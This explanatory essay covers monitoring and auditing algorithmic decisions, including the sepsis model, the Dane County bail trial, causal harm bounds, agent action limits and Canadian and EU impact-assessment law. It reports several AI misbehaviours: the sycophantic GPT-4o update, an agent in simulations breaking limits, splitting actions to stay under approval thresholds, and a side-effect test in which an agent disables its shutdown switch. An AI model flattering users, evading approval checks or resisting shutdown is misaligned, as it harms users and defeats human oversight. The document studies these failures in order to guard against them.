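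This fault was present from the start, so it was not drift. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such data by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered. The model's AUROC was 0.87 with all predictions up to discharge, 0.62 with only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 with only those made before any sign of treatment. Before treatment, when a warning would have been most useful, the model did slightly worse than guessing. A monitor that used Epic's labels as its reference could have reported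 that everything was normal. The Michigan validation appeared about three years after the model's release.

The surge of alerts in 2020 was a separate problem, and its cause is less certain. Finlayson and colleagues attribute it to a changed relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. The study that counted alerts at 24 hospitals gives a simpler explanation: hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker, which would be a change in the inputs. That study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show which explanation is right.

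Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version performed clearly better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Staff would still have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

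### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. A single agreeable reply is not unusual, so the problem was mostly how often the model agreed.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before a model update was released, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update.

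The user trial compared the old and new versions, as a two-sample test should, but it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which flattery can raise. The update had also introduced a training reward based on those ratings, so OpenAI was checking the model partly with a signal that, by its own account, had probably helped cause the fault.

By Sunday 27 April, three days after the release began, user feedback and other signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day. OpenAI then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

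OpenAI has since begun to replay past conversations with a new model before release and count how often it misbehaves. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports a test on four GPT-5-series models with about 1.3 million conversations. For one of them, GPT-5.4, the researchers committed to their forecasts before seeing any data from real use. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they predicted the direction of change correctly 92 per cent of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replayed conversations match real use much more closely than invented prompts do. Still, the direction of change is easier to predict than the rate, and old conversations can't include uses that people discover later.

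### Three infrastructure faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the computers and software that run Claude. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began to send some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long texts. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change raised the share, which peaked at 16 per cent in one hour on 31 August. A misconfiguration on 25 August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third fault, from the same week, sometimes discarded the most probable next word. An old workaround had hidden it until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

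Users complained from early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. Its benchmarks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August. It reversed the misconfiguration on 2 September, after eight days, and deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began.

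The routing error was hard to see in an average. Suppose, using invented rates, that Claude succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks on the right server and 60 per cent on the wrong one. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, overall success falls by 0.16 percentage points, and an evaluator would need more than 560,000 tasks for the drop to reach three standard errors. If 16 per cent are misrouted, she would need about 1,400. If she compared the two kinds of server directly, about 90 tasks on each would be enough. Monitoring by group is therefore as useful for machines and software versions as it is for people.

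Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of people who used the coding tool Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, a check for unexpected characters and a plan to test quality continuously on its live systems.

Users were again the first to notice a problem in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces their complaints to three changes in the product around the model. One reduced the default amount of reasoning. Another was meant to delete old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but from 26 March until 10 April a bug deleted it at every later turn. The third was an instruction to write less. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, and the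 instruction lowered scores on one of them by 3 per cent. Each change affected different users at different times, and Anthropic's tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. Testing the servers would not have been enough, because the faults were in the product. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the same version of Claude Code as its customers.

### Late outcomes, seasons and faulty references

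Outcomes often arrive too late to reveal a problem quickly. If a lender needs two years to learn who repaid, this month's accuracy figure describes decisions from two years ago, and only those on applicants it approved. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* suggests checking predictions continuously as outcomes arrive, because a validation measures performance only at one point in time. Continuous checking can detect a problem sooner once outcomes are known, but it doesn't make the outcomes arrive any sooner.

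A useful alert can also change the outcome that would have proved it right. Suppose a hospital's model flags 10 of every 100 patients, and 4 of them would develop sepsis without extra treatment. If the alerts lead doctors to prevent 2 of those cases, the model's precision appears to be 20 per cent when it is really 40. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, warn that a hospital might abandon a good model for this reason. Their correction is

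true precision = observed precision − (change in the overall rate of sepsis / share of patients flagged)

In the example, this is 0.20 − (−0.02 / 0.10) = 0.40. The method worked in simulations, but it needs a sound estimate of how well the treatment works. The bias can also make a model look better than it is. In the 2026 validation of Epic's model, orders for antibiotics and cultures were part of the definition of sepsis, so an alert could have appeared correct because it prompted those orders.

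Seasonal changes also cause false alarms. A shop that gets more refund requests every January should compare each January with earlier ones, but it will need several years of data to learn the normal range.

A moving reference period can also hide a gradual change. Suppose a lender with 1,000 applicants a week compares each week's refusal rate with the average of the previous four. If the rate rises by half a point a week, the gap stays at about 1.25 points, well within limits of nearly 4 points, while refusals climb from 20 to 46 per cent in a year. With a fixed reference period, the lender would detect the rise within about two months, but would still miss any fault already present in that period. Only a check that doesn't rely on the reference data can find such a fault. The Michigan researchers found the fault in Epic's model because they used their own definition of sepsis instead of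 the one Epic had used to build it.

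## Estimating what a decision changes for those affected

A control chart can show a lender that its refusal rate has risen from 20 to 35 per cent, but it cannot show whether the extra refusals hurt anyone. Some of the rejected applicants may have borrowed elsewhere, and others may be better off without the debt. The decision effect is the difference between what happened after a decision and what would have happened under the alternative.

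Suppose the lender wants to know whether refusals lead to hardship, which it defines as falling two months behind on rent or bills within a year. Each applicant has two potential outcomes, Y(refused) and Y(approved). Each is 1 if she would be in hardship after that decision and 0 if she would not. The effect of refusing her is

Y(refused) − Y(approved)

This is 1 if the refusal puts her in hardship, −1 if it prevents a hardship that the loan repayments would have caused, and 0 if she would end up the same either way.

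For any applicant, only one of the two outcomes happens. A lender that refuses Ana in March could approve her in September, but by then her job, her debts and the refusal itself may have changed her situation. An investigator can rerun the refund agent from the same point, but can't return Ana to her circumstances in March. Kallus (2022) explains in *What's the Harm?* that this inability to observe both outcomes is the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers usually work around it by estimating averages. If two groups of applicants are alike except for the decision, the difference between their hardship rates is the decision's average effect on hardship.

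### Outcomes that a lender never sees

Researchers can ask refused applicants a year later whether they are behind on their bills, but can't find out whether they would have repaid a loan they never got. Suppose a lender approves 800 of 1,000 applicants, and 40 of the 800 default. Anywhere from none to all of the 200 it refused might have defaulted, so if it had approved everyone, the default rate would have been between 4 and 24 per cent. The lender's records alone can't narrow that range. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the lender's decisions select which cases get a label of "repaid" or "defaulted".

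A common shortcut is to fit a model to the 800 approved applicants and use it to predict whether the other 200 would have repaid. This works only if approved and refused applicants with the same recorded facts would repay equally often. Loan officers may have refused people for reasons that never reached the records, such as an evasive answer in an interview, and the model would then overestimate how often those people would have repaid. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) identifies such unrecorded reasons as a main obstacle to judging human decisions. The lender also can't fully test a new model that would approve some of the 200, because it has no repayment outcomes for them.

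### Finding a fair comparison

In a randomised trial, the lender decides some applications at random. For example, it might approve a random half of the applicants who score between 55 and 64, then compare the two groups' hardship rates a year later. Apart from the decision, the groups differ only by chance, and these differences tend to be smaller in larger groups. The design still assumes that the decision about one applicant doesn't affect another's outcome, which would be false if refused applicants relied on approved relatives for money. The lender must also trace nearly everyone, since the people in hardship may be the hardest to reach. Amsterdam could have run a trial like this in its 2023 welfare pilot by leaving a random half of the applications with the old manual process.

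If a lender won't draw lots, an evaluator can sometimes estimate the effect of refusal by comparing applicants just below and just above the pass mark. An applicant with 59 points hardly differs from one with 60, but the lender refuses the first and approves the second. Suppose that, a year later, 25 per cent of applicants just below the pass mark are in hardship, compared with 15 per cent of those just above it. Near the pass mark, refusal then raises hardship by 10 percentage points. With 400 applicants on each side, the 95 per cent margin of error, calculated as for the refund agent's reruns, is about 5.5 points either way.

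This comparison assumes that nothing else changes at 60 points and that nobody can manipulate which side of 60 a score falls on. If loan officers raise favoured applicants from 59 to 60, the two groups are no longer alike. An analyst can check for an unusually large number of scores at exactly 60, and for sudden jumps there in facts that predate the decision, such as age. The result also holds only near the pass mark. Ana scored 45, so the effect of refusing someone like her could be larger, smaller or the reverse.

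Off-policy evaluation estimates, from records of old decisions, how a different rule would have turned out. It needs old decisions that varied between similar people, and it gives more weight to the cases that the old process made rare:

estimated hardship rate = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / e(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × yᵢ

Here xᵢ stands for the recorded facts about applicant i, aᵢ is the decision she got, and yᵢ is 1 if she ended up in hardship. For people with the same recorded facts, the old process made that decision with probability e, and the new rule would make it with probability π.

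Suppose loan officers used their own judgement on 1,000 borderline applicants, half of whom had permanent jobs. They approved 400 of the 500 with permanent jobs, and 40 of those 400 ended up in hardship. They approved only 100 of the other 500, and 30 of those ended up in hardship. The lender wants to know what would happen if it approved everyone. The hardship rate among approved applicants was 70 out of 500, or 14 per cent, but most of them had permanent jobs. An approved applicant with a permanent job had an 80 per cent chance of approval, so she counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. One without a permanent job had a 20 per cent chance and counts 5 times. Refused applicants count zero times, because the new rule would refuse nobody. The estimate is

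(40 × 1.25 + 30 × 5) / 1,000 = 20 per cent

Kallus's analysis relies on the same assumptions as this one. The recorded facts must account for everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. If the officers approved people without permanent jobs only when they seemed unusually careful with money, the true figure is above 20 per cent. Every kind of applicant must also have had some chance of receiving each decision the new rule might make. If the officers had approved only 1 per cent of a group, each approval would count 100 times, and one unlucky borrower could swing the result. Ana's lender never approves anyone with 45 points, so for her the formula divides by zero. To learn about people like her, the lender would have to approve a few of them at random and accept some losses.

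### How many people a refusal harms

An average effect of 10 points doesn't mean that refusal harms exactly 10 per cent of applicants near the threshold. It might harm more and spare others. Applicants fall into four types, according to what would happen to them after each decision. The table shows two ways of dividing 100 of them, both of which fit the observed rates:

| Type of applicant | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
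|---|---|---|
| In hardship either way | 15 | 0 |
| In hardship only if refused | 10 | 25 |
| In hardship only if approved | 0 | 15 |
| Not in hardship either way | 75 | 60 |

If the lender refused all 100, the people in the top two rows would be in hardship, which makes 25 in both columns. If it approved all 100, the people in the first and third rows would be, which makes 15. The number harmed by refusal can't exceed 25, because only 25 refused people are in hardship. It can't be below 10, because at most 15 of those 25 would have been in hardship anyway. With r as the hardship rate after refusal and a as the rate after approval, Kallus's general result becomes

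max(0, r − a) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(r, 1 − a)

which gives 10 to 25 per cent. These bounds are the tightest possible with these two rates, and more applicants would make the rates more precise without bringing the bounds together. The same reasoning produced the earlier range of 50 to 70 refund refusals that depended on a customer's note.

If the two hardship rates were both 25 per cent, the average effect would be zero, but refusal could still harm up to 25 per cent of applicants. Kallus argues that a change with no average effect therefore can't be called harmless.

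Some borrowers take on repayments they can't afford. If an analyst assumed that a loan never causes hardship, the third row would be empty and the share harmed would be exactly 10 per cent, but it is safer to narrow the range with more facts about the applicants. Suppose one applicant in five has irregular work, and 85 per cent of this group end up in hardship if refused and 75 per cent if approved. Among the rest, the rates are 10 per cent and zero. The overall rates are still 25 and 15 per cent. But nobody with regular work ends up in hardship if approved, so refusal harms exactly 10 per cent of them. Among those with irregular work, it harms between 10 and 25 per cent. The overall range shrinks to between 10 and 13 per cent.

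Kallus proves that the range narrows to a single value only if the recorded facts determine the outcome of at least one of the two decisions for practically every applicant, as they did here for people with regular work. Real records hardly ever meet this condition.

Of the 25 refused people in hardship, at least 10 would have avoided it with a loan, but nobody can tell which ones. A refused applicant who is behind on her rent looks the same in the data whether or not a loan would have prevented her hardship. The share who would have avoided hardship could be anything from 40 to 100 per cent, so these figures can't establish that the refusal more likely than not caused hers. They could still justify a remedy for the whole group, such as a second review for everyone who narrowly misses the pass mark.

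### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

Few operators can assign loans or jail at random, but many can randomise who sees an algorithm's advice. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, which they believe was the first in a real criminal court. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the person can go free on a signed promise to return or must first deposit cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores meant to help with that choice, is based on the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history. It rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag for violent crime. A further formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

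A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them in even-numbered cases, and decided without it in odd-numbered ones. Judges always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and they sometimes heard about the person's job and family. The trial covered cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

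The trial randomised the advice and left the bail decision to the judge, so the selective labels problem remained. If a judge sets cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to compare the judge's mistakes with and without the advice anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 per cent of arrested people would commit no new crime if released without bail. Without the scores, the judge releases 55 per cent of all arrested people without bail and sees no new crime from them, so another 15 per cent had to post bail unnecessarily. With the scores, the first figure is 57 per cent, so the second must be 13. The researchers don't know the 70 per cent, but chance makes it the same in both groups, apart from luck, and it cancels out:

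change in unnecessary bail = −(change in releases without a new crime)

This requires that showing the judge the scores affects people's behaviour only through the bail decision. That would fail if, for example, the judge told people their scores and this frightened some of them into behaving.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 cases, about 40 per cent of the trial. With the scores, the judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often, but made no fewer mistakes. Following the recommendation every time would have led to more unnecessary bail. By their counts, it was for cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the judge set cash bail in about 25 per cent. The evidence clearly favoured the judge alone over the recommendation if an unnecessary bail order counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that,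 it was inconclusive. Llama 3, an older language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the scores changed some decisions in the full trial. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, 45 per cent went free without bail when the judge had the scores, compared with 58 per cent when the judge didn't. In the group where the judge had the scores, 28 per cent of people committed a new crime, compared with 27 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial also found no significant change in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

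Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. People with high scores missed court dates only slightly more often than people with low ones, so the scores may have carried little information. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrested people would misbehave after release on a promise but not after bail, or after a low bail but not a higher one. If those people were spread evenly, moving 13 per cent of a group from release to bail would prevent misbehaviour in only about 0.65 per cent of the group (0.13 × 0.05). With so few such people, even a very good score could have made little difference. The 5 per cent estimate needs some caution because, like the second row of the loan table, it is the share of people of one type, which a trial can't measure without extra assumptions.

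A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from 3 January 2020 Dane County would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody. These findings appeared in final form four years later.

### When people get used to an algorithm

A judge who has seen a hundred algorithmic scores may come to rely on them, learn to ignore them or get better at spotting their mistakes. She may also start to estimate the score herself when none is provided, which would blur the comparison between cases with and without scores. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

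The effect of the advice can be split into parts. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors who have never had a diagnostic tool are right 70 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent on the day they first use it. Doctors who have used it for a year are right 74 per cent of the time with it, and 66 per cent if the hospital takes it away.

- **Immediate effect:** 80 − 70 = +10 points.
- **Habituation effect:** 74 − 80 = −6 points.
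- **Global effect:** 74 − 70 = +4 points, the sum of the two above.
- **Skilling effect:** 66 − 70 = −4 points, a loss of the doctors' own skill.

A short trial of this tool would show a gain of 10 points, but a hospital that adopted it would soon have a gain of only 4. If the tool failed, the hospital's doctors would also do worse than they did before adopting it.

Randomising case by case, as in Dane County, gives a biased estimate when exposure to the tool changes users' habits. If the tool appears in half of the cases, users get only half the exposure they would get after full adoption. Suppose an algorithm is right 80 per cent of the time and full exposure makes users 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. Each extra agreement is right in 80 per cent of cases and wrong in 20 per cent, so the habit improves accuracy by 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 12 percentage points. In a simple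 model that Wang and Baiocchi analyse, a long trial with the tool in half of the cases would detect only 6 of those points. If users instead learned to ignore the tool after seeing it make mistakes, the trial would overstate its benefit.

Their alternative is to randomise decision-makers. Some always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it at staggered times. This design can estimate each effect separately, but it needs many more participants. In simulations where decision-makers came to rely on the tool more over time, it estimated the overall effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only with at least about 175 decision-makers when their habits changed strongly, and about 3,700 when they changed weakly. A single county court could never recruit that many judges. Imai and colleagues tested whether earlier cases affected later decisions and found no sign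 that they did, but acknowledge that the test may have been too weak to detect an effect. The Dane County result is therefore good evidence about a trial in which judges had the scores half of the time, but weaker evidence about a court that always has them.

Wang and Baiocchi assume a fixed algorithm that gives one recommendation, so their method does not cover a language model that writes long answers and adapts to its user.

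### Rating an agent's actions before they run

A lender can study its refusals a year later and change its rule. An AI agent that can delete records or send payments needs a check before it acts, when no outcome exists yet. The operator has to estimate how likely the action is to be wrong, how badly a mistake would hurt each person, how many people it would reach and how much of the damage someone could undo. A rough way to combine these is

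expected loss = chance of error × loss per person × people affected × (1 − share that can be undone)

The table applies this to a shop's agent, with invented figures in euros:

| Action | Chance of error | Loss per person | People affected | Share that can be undone | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 5% | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Pay a refund of 50 | 5% | 50 | 1 | 50% | 1.25 |
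| Email every customer | 1% | 2 | 10,000 | 0% | 200 |
| Delete old records, with a tested backup | 0.1% | 20 | 100,000 | 95% | 100 |
| Delete old records, without a backup | 0.1% | 20 | 100,000 | 0% | 2,000 |

The shop might let the agent look up orders freely, log every refund, require a person's approval for mass emails and block any deletion that has no backup. In the last two rows, making the deletion reversible with a backup cuts the expected loss by a factor of 20 without making the agent more reliable. The shop can also test a backup much more easily than the agent's judgement.

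The chance of error is usually the least reliable estimate. To be 95 per cent confident that it is below 0.1 per cent, the shop would need about 3,000 comparable test runs without a mistake. Rerunning the agent won't expose a mistake that it makes every time. For actions that could ruin the business or injure someone, it is safer to require approval whatever the formula gives, because a tiny estimated probability shouldn't outweigh an enormous loss.

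Rating actions one at a time can also miss a large total. A thousand refunds have an expected loss of 1,250, more than six times that of the mass email, even though each refund looks minor. If the agent has misread the policy, many errors will occur at once. The shop therefore needs limits on daily totals as well as on single payments. An agent could split one large action into many small ones, each below the approval threshold.

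The program that carries out the agent's commands should enforce these limits, because the model may violate them, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations.

### Penalising side effects

Nobody can list every harmful action in advance. Some researchers have therefore tried to build a general measure of side effects into the agent itself. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the idea that a damaging action usually interferes with many goals at once. Spilling paint in a factory, for instance, gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could still achieve them:

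penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current situation, a is the action and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could still collect for extra goal i if it took that action now and then pursued only that goal. The agent chooses actions by an adjusted reward:

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the agent's reward for its real task, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose a shop's agent has to free up storage and has three extra goals, each with a value of 10 if it does nothing. Deleting old records earns a task reward of 1 but leaves the three values at 10, 1 and 4, for a penalty of 15. Archiving them earns 0.9 and leaves the values at 10, 9 and 10, for a penalty of 1. With λ at 0.5, deletion scores 1 − 0.5 × 15/30 = 0.75 and archiving scores 0.9 − 0.5 × 1/30 ≈ 0.88, so the agent archives the records.

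The extra goals don't need to resemble what people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and tested the method in small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a target without side effects such as getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner. As few as five goals were enough. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that a single random goal let agents avoid many side effects in more complex simulations.

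The result depends on what the agent compares its action with. If it compares the world with its starting state, it may try to stop changes that would happen anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If it compares the world with one in which it had never acted, it may undo its own good work. A robot rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt could collect its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, as it would have been without the robot. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) also favours that comparison, for this penalty and a related one.

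But that comparison can miss delayed effects. In one test, the agent would be switched off unless it disabled the switch within two steps. If staying on is the only extra goal, disabling the switch at once should carry a penalty of about 250, the value of staying on under the settings Turner and colleagues used. The formula gives a penalty of 1, because an agent that does nothing in the first step can still disable the switch in the second, so it loses almost none of its ability to stay on by waiting. The basic version of the method failed this test. Simulating both choices several steps ahead solves the problem in theory, but it requires a good model of the agent's surroundings, and a shop's agent doesn't have one for its customers.

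Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, add that the original method gives no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often harm occurs. They adapt it to language-model agents by replacing the extra goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models. They also raise λ after each bad outcome and lower it after safe ones. This adjustment suits frequent, small mistakes that someone notices quickly, but it offers little protection against a first mistake that nobody can undo.

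The original penalty also measures what the agent can still do, which is a poor guide to how its decisions affect people. An agent that wrongly refuses a refund keeps nearly all its options, so it would receive almost no penalty, while the customer loses her money. For a shop or a lender, having a person estimate a decision's severity, reach and reversibility remains more useful, even though the numbers are rough.

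## Legal duties to assess, explain and review decisions

The law requires many public bodies and some companies to write an impact assessment, which is a documented estimate, made before or during use, of whom a system may harm or benefit and how. They may also have to give the people affected an explanation and a human review. By contrast, a shop that rates its agent's actions by expected loss does so voluntarily and can keep the figures private.

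In 2019, Canada's federal government introduced a duty for its departments to assess the impact of automated systems they use to make or support decisions about people and businesses. It publishes the scoring rules, so anyone can work through an assessment.

### How Canada scores a system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. Each answer carries points. Questions about data can add at most 55 risk points, questions about impact at most 52, and questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision at most 62 combined. The impact questions cover a decision's effects on people's rights, health and finances, how long the effects last, and whether anyone can reverse them.

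That makes 169 possible risk points and 77 possible mitigation points. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels: I up to 25 per cent, II up to 50, III up to 75 and IV above that.

Suppose a benefits office's system has 90 risk points, which is 53 per cent, or Level III. The office can reduce this score if it earns at least 80 per cent of the 77 mitigation points, which is 61.6. With 61 points the system stays at Level III, but with 62 its score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, which is Level II.

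That one point matters because the level determines what the office has to do. These are some of the requirements in the April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Final decision | System may make it | System may make it | A person | A person |
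| Staff training | None | Documentation | Courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The required explanation also depends on the level. At Level I, the department can publish a general explanation of common results. At Levels III and IV, it must tell everyone it refuses what the principal factors behind the decision were. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments in June 2025 strengthened the directive's rules on transparency, testing and senior officials' accountability, and added more detailed questions to the assessment.

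One weakness of the scoring is that severe effects alone do not put a system above Level II, where no person has to make the final decision. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and type of decision, and no other risk points, would have 60 points, or 36 per cent. A real system with such severe effects would probably get points elsewhere too, but it would need about 26 more to reach Level III.

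The other weakness is the rule that a department should choose the lowest-scoring option when it can't answer a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. For risk questions, though, a department that never checked whether its decisions are reversible can get a lower score than one that checked and found that they aren't. Giving unknown risks the highest score would remove this incentive not to check.

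### Paperwork or leverage

Sceptics fear that officials will treat assessments as mere paperwork needed for a project to go ahead. This could happen in Canada, because the department that wants the system answers the assessment questions and picks the expert reviewers. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* makes the department responsible for vetting reviewers and dealing with their conflicts of interest, including payment for the review. Before the amendments of 2023 and 2025, a consultation paper, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, listed peer review, periodic review and the timing of publication among the challenges.

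According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 federal institutions. It applies even if an officer makes the final decision after seeing a score or a summary. But the Canada Revenue Agency is exempt, and so are systems from before April 2020 until a department changes them significantly. Retraining a model doesn't count as such a change unless it significantly affects what the system can do. This exception is generous, because retraining can alter who gets refused while the system's purpose and functions stay the same.

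The opposing view is that outsiders can use a published assessment. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, reports that Canada's employment and transport agencies, its veterans' department and its national police have all assessed systems this way. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an interview from the same research with an immigration and refugee lawyer who reads the published assessments to understand how algorithms affect decisions about his clients. Without them, he might not know that a system was being used.

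Some assessments also commit a department to checks that produce evidence of a model's errors. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that sorts employment insurance work describes random manual checks on claims where the model expects no change in benefit. This is a practical way to address the selective labels problem, because officers would otherwise have little reason to open those claims, and nobody would learn how many the model had wrongly set aside. However, the assessment records only a plan, and a claimant's lawyer would also want to know how many errors the checks found.

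Both views fit the evidence. One lawyer's experience is an example of leverage, but it does not establish how often leverage occurs. Finding out whether assessments reduce harm would require comparing assessed systems with similar systems that were not assessed. The case for leverage also depends on assessments being published, however, and European law has weaker publication requirements.

### The two European assessments

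The European Union has separate impact assessments for personal data and artificial intelligence. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires a company or public body to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. This includes automated scoring that leads to decisions with serious consequences. The organisation must describe what it will do with the data, justify why it needs to, and set out the risks and safeguards. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the regulator before it starts using the data. The assessment does not produce a score, and there is no general duty to publish it.

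The second comes from the European Union's AI Act, which lists "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and welfare. Under *Article 27*, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they deploy most of these systems. So must companies that score people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. They must state how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may harm, who will oversee it, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to the authority that supervises the market.

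In Europe, a lender like Ana's would need both assessments. A private employer that screens job applicants would usually need only the first, although the AI Act counts hiring as high-risk. This gap is odd because being turned down for a job can hurt more than being refused a loan.

The two assessments overlap, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets an operator reuse relevant parts of the data protection assessment in the fundamental rights assessment. It also requires the EU's AI Office to provide a questionnaire, if possible with an automated tool. Reuse avoids duplicated work, but the reused parts may cover how a lender stores Ana's records in much more detail than what happens to her after a refusal. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, count 23 rights that the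 AI Act identifies and argue that AI can also affect other rights.

An assessment written before launch can't cover problems that appear only in live use, such as the bias that reversed direction in Amsterdam's welfare pilot. Article 27 requires operators to update an assessment when it becomes outdated, but they will know it is out of date only if they keep measuring outcomes by group.

### What an affected person can demand in Europe

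Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still request human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people ask for their data and for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

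The word "solely" in Article 22 gave companies a way to avoid the article. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, write that many lawyers thought Article 22 didn't apply if a person's involvement ensured that each case was looked at, and that it hardly mattered whether that person simply deferred to the machine.

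The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA calculated the scores and banks decided on the loans, so each could claim the other was responsible. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender's choice depends heavily on it. If a bureau gave Ana her 45 points and her bank almost always refused people with that score, she could invoke Article 22 against the bureau.

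In February 2025 the court decided how much such a company must explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Ísland.is' *Obligation to inform in automatic decision-making* (2025), a notice on Iceland's government portal, summarises the ruling as requiring the company to tell the person about the process and rules it actually applied in reaching the decision.

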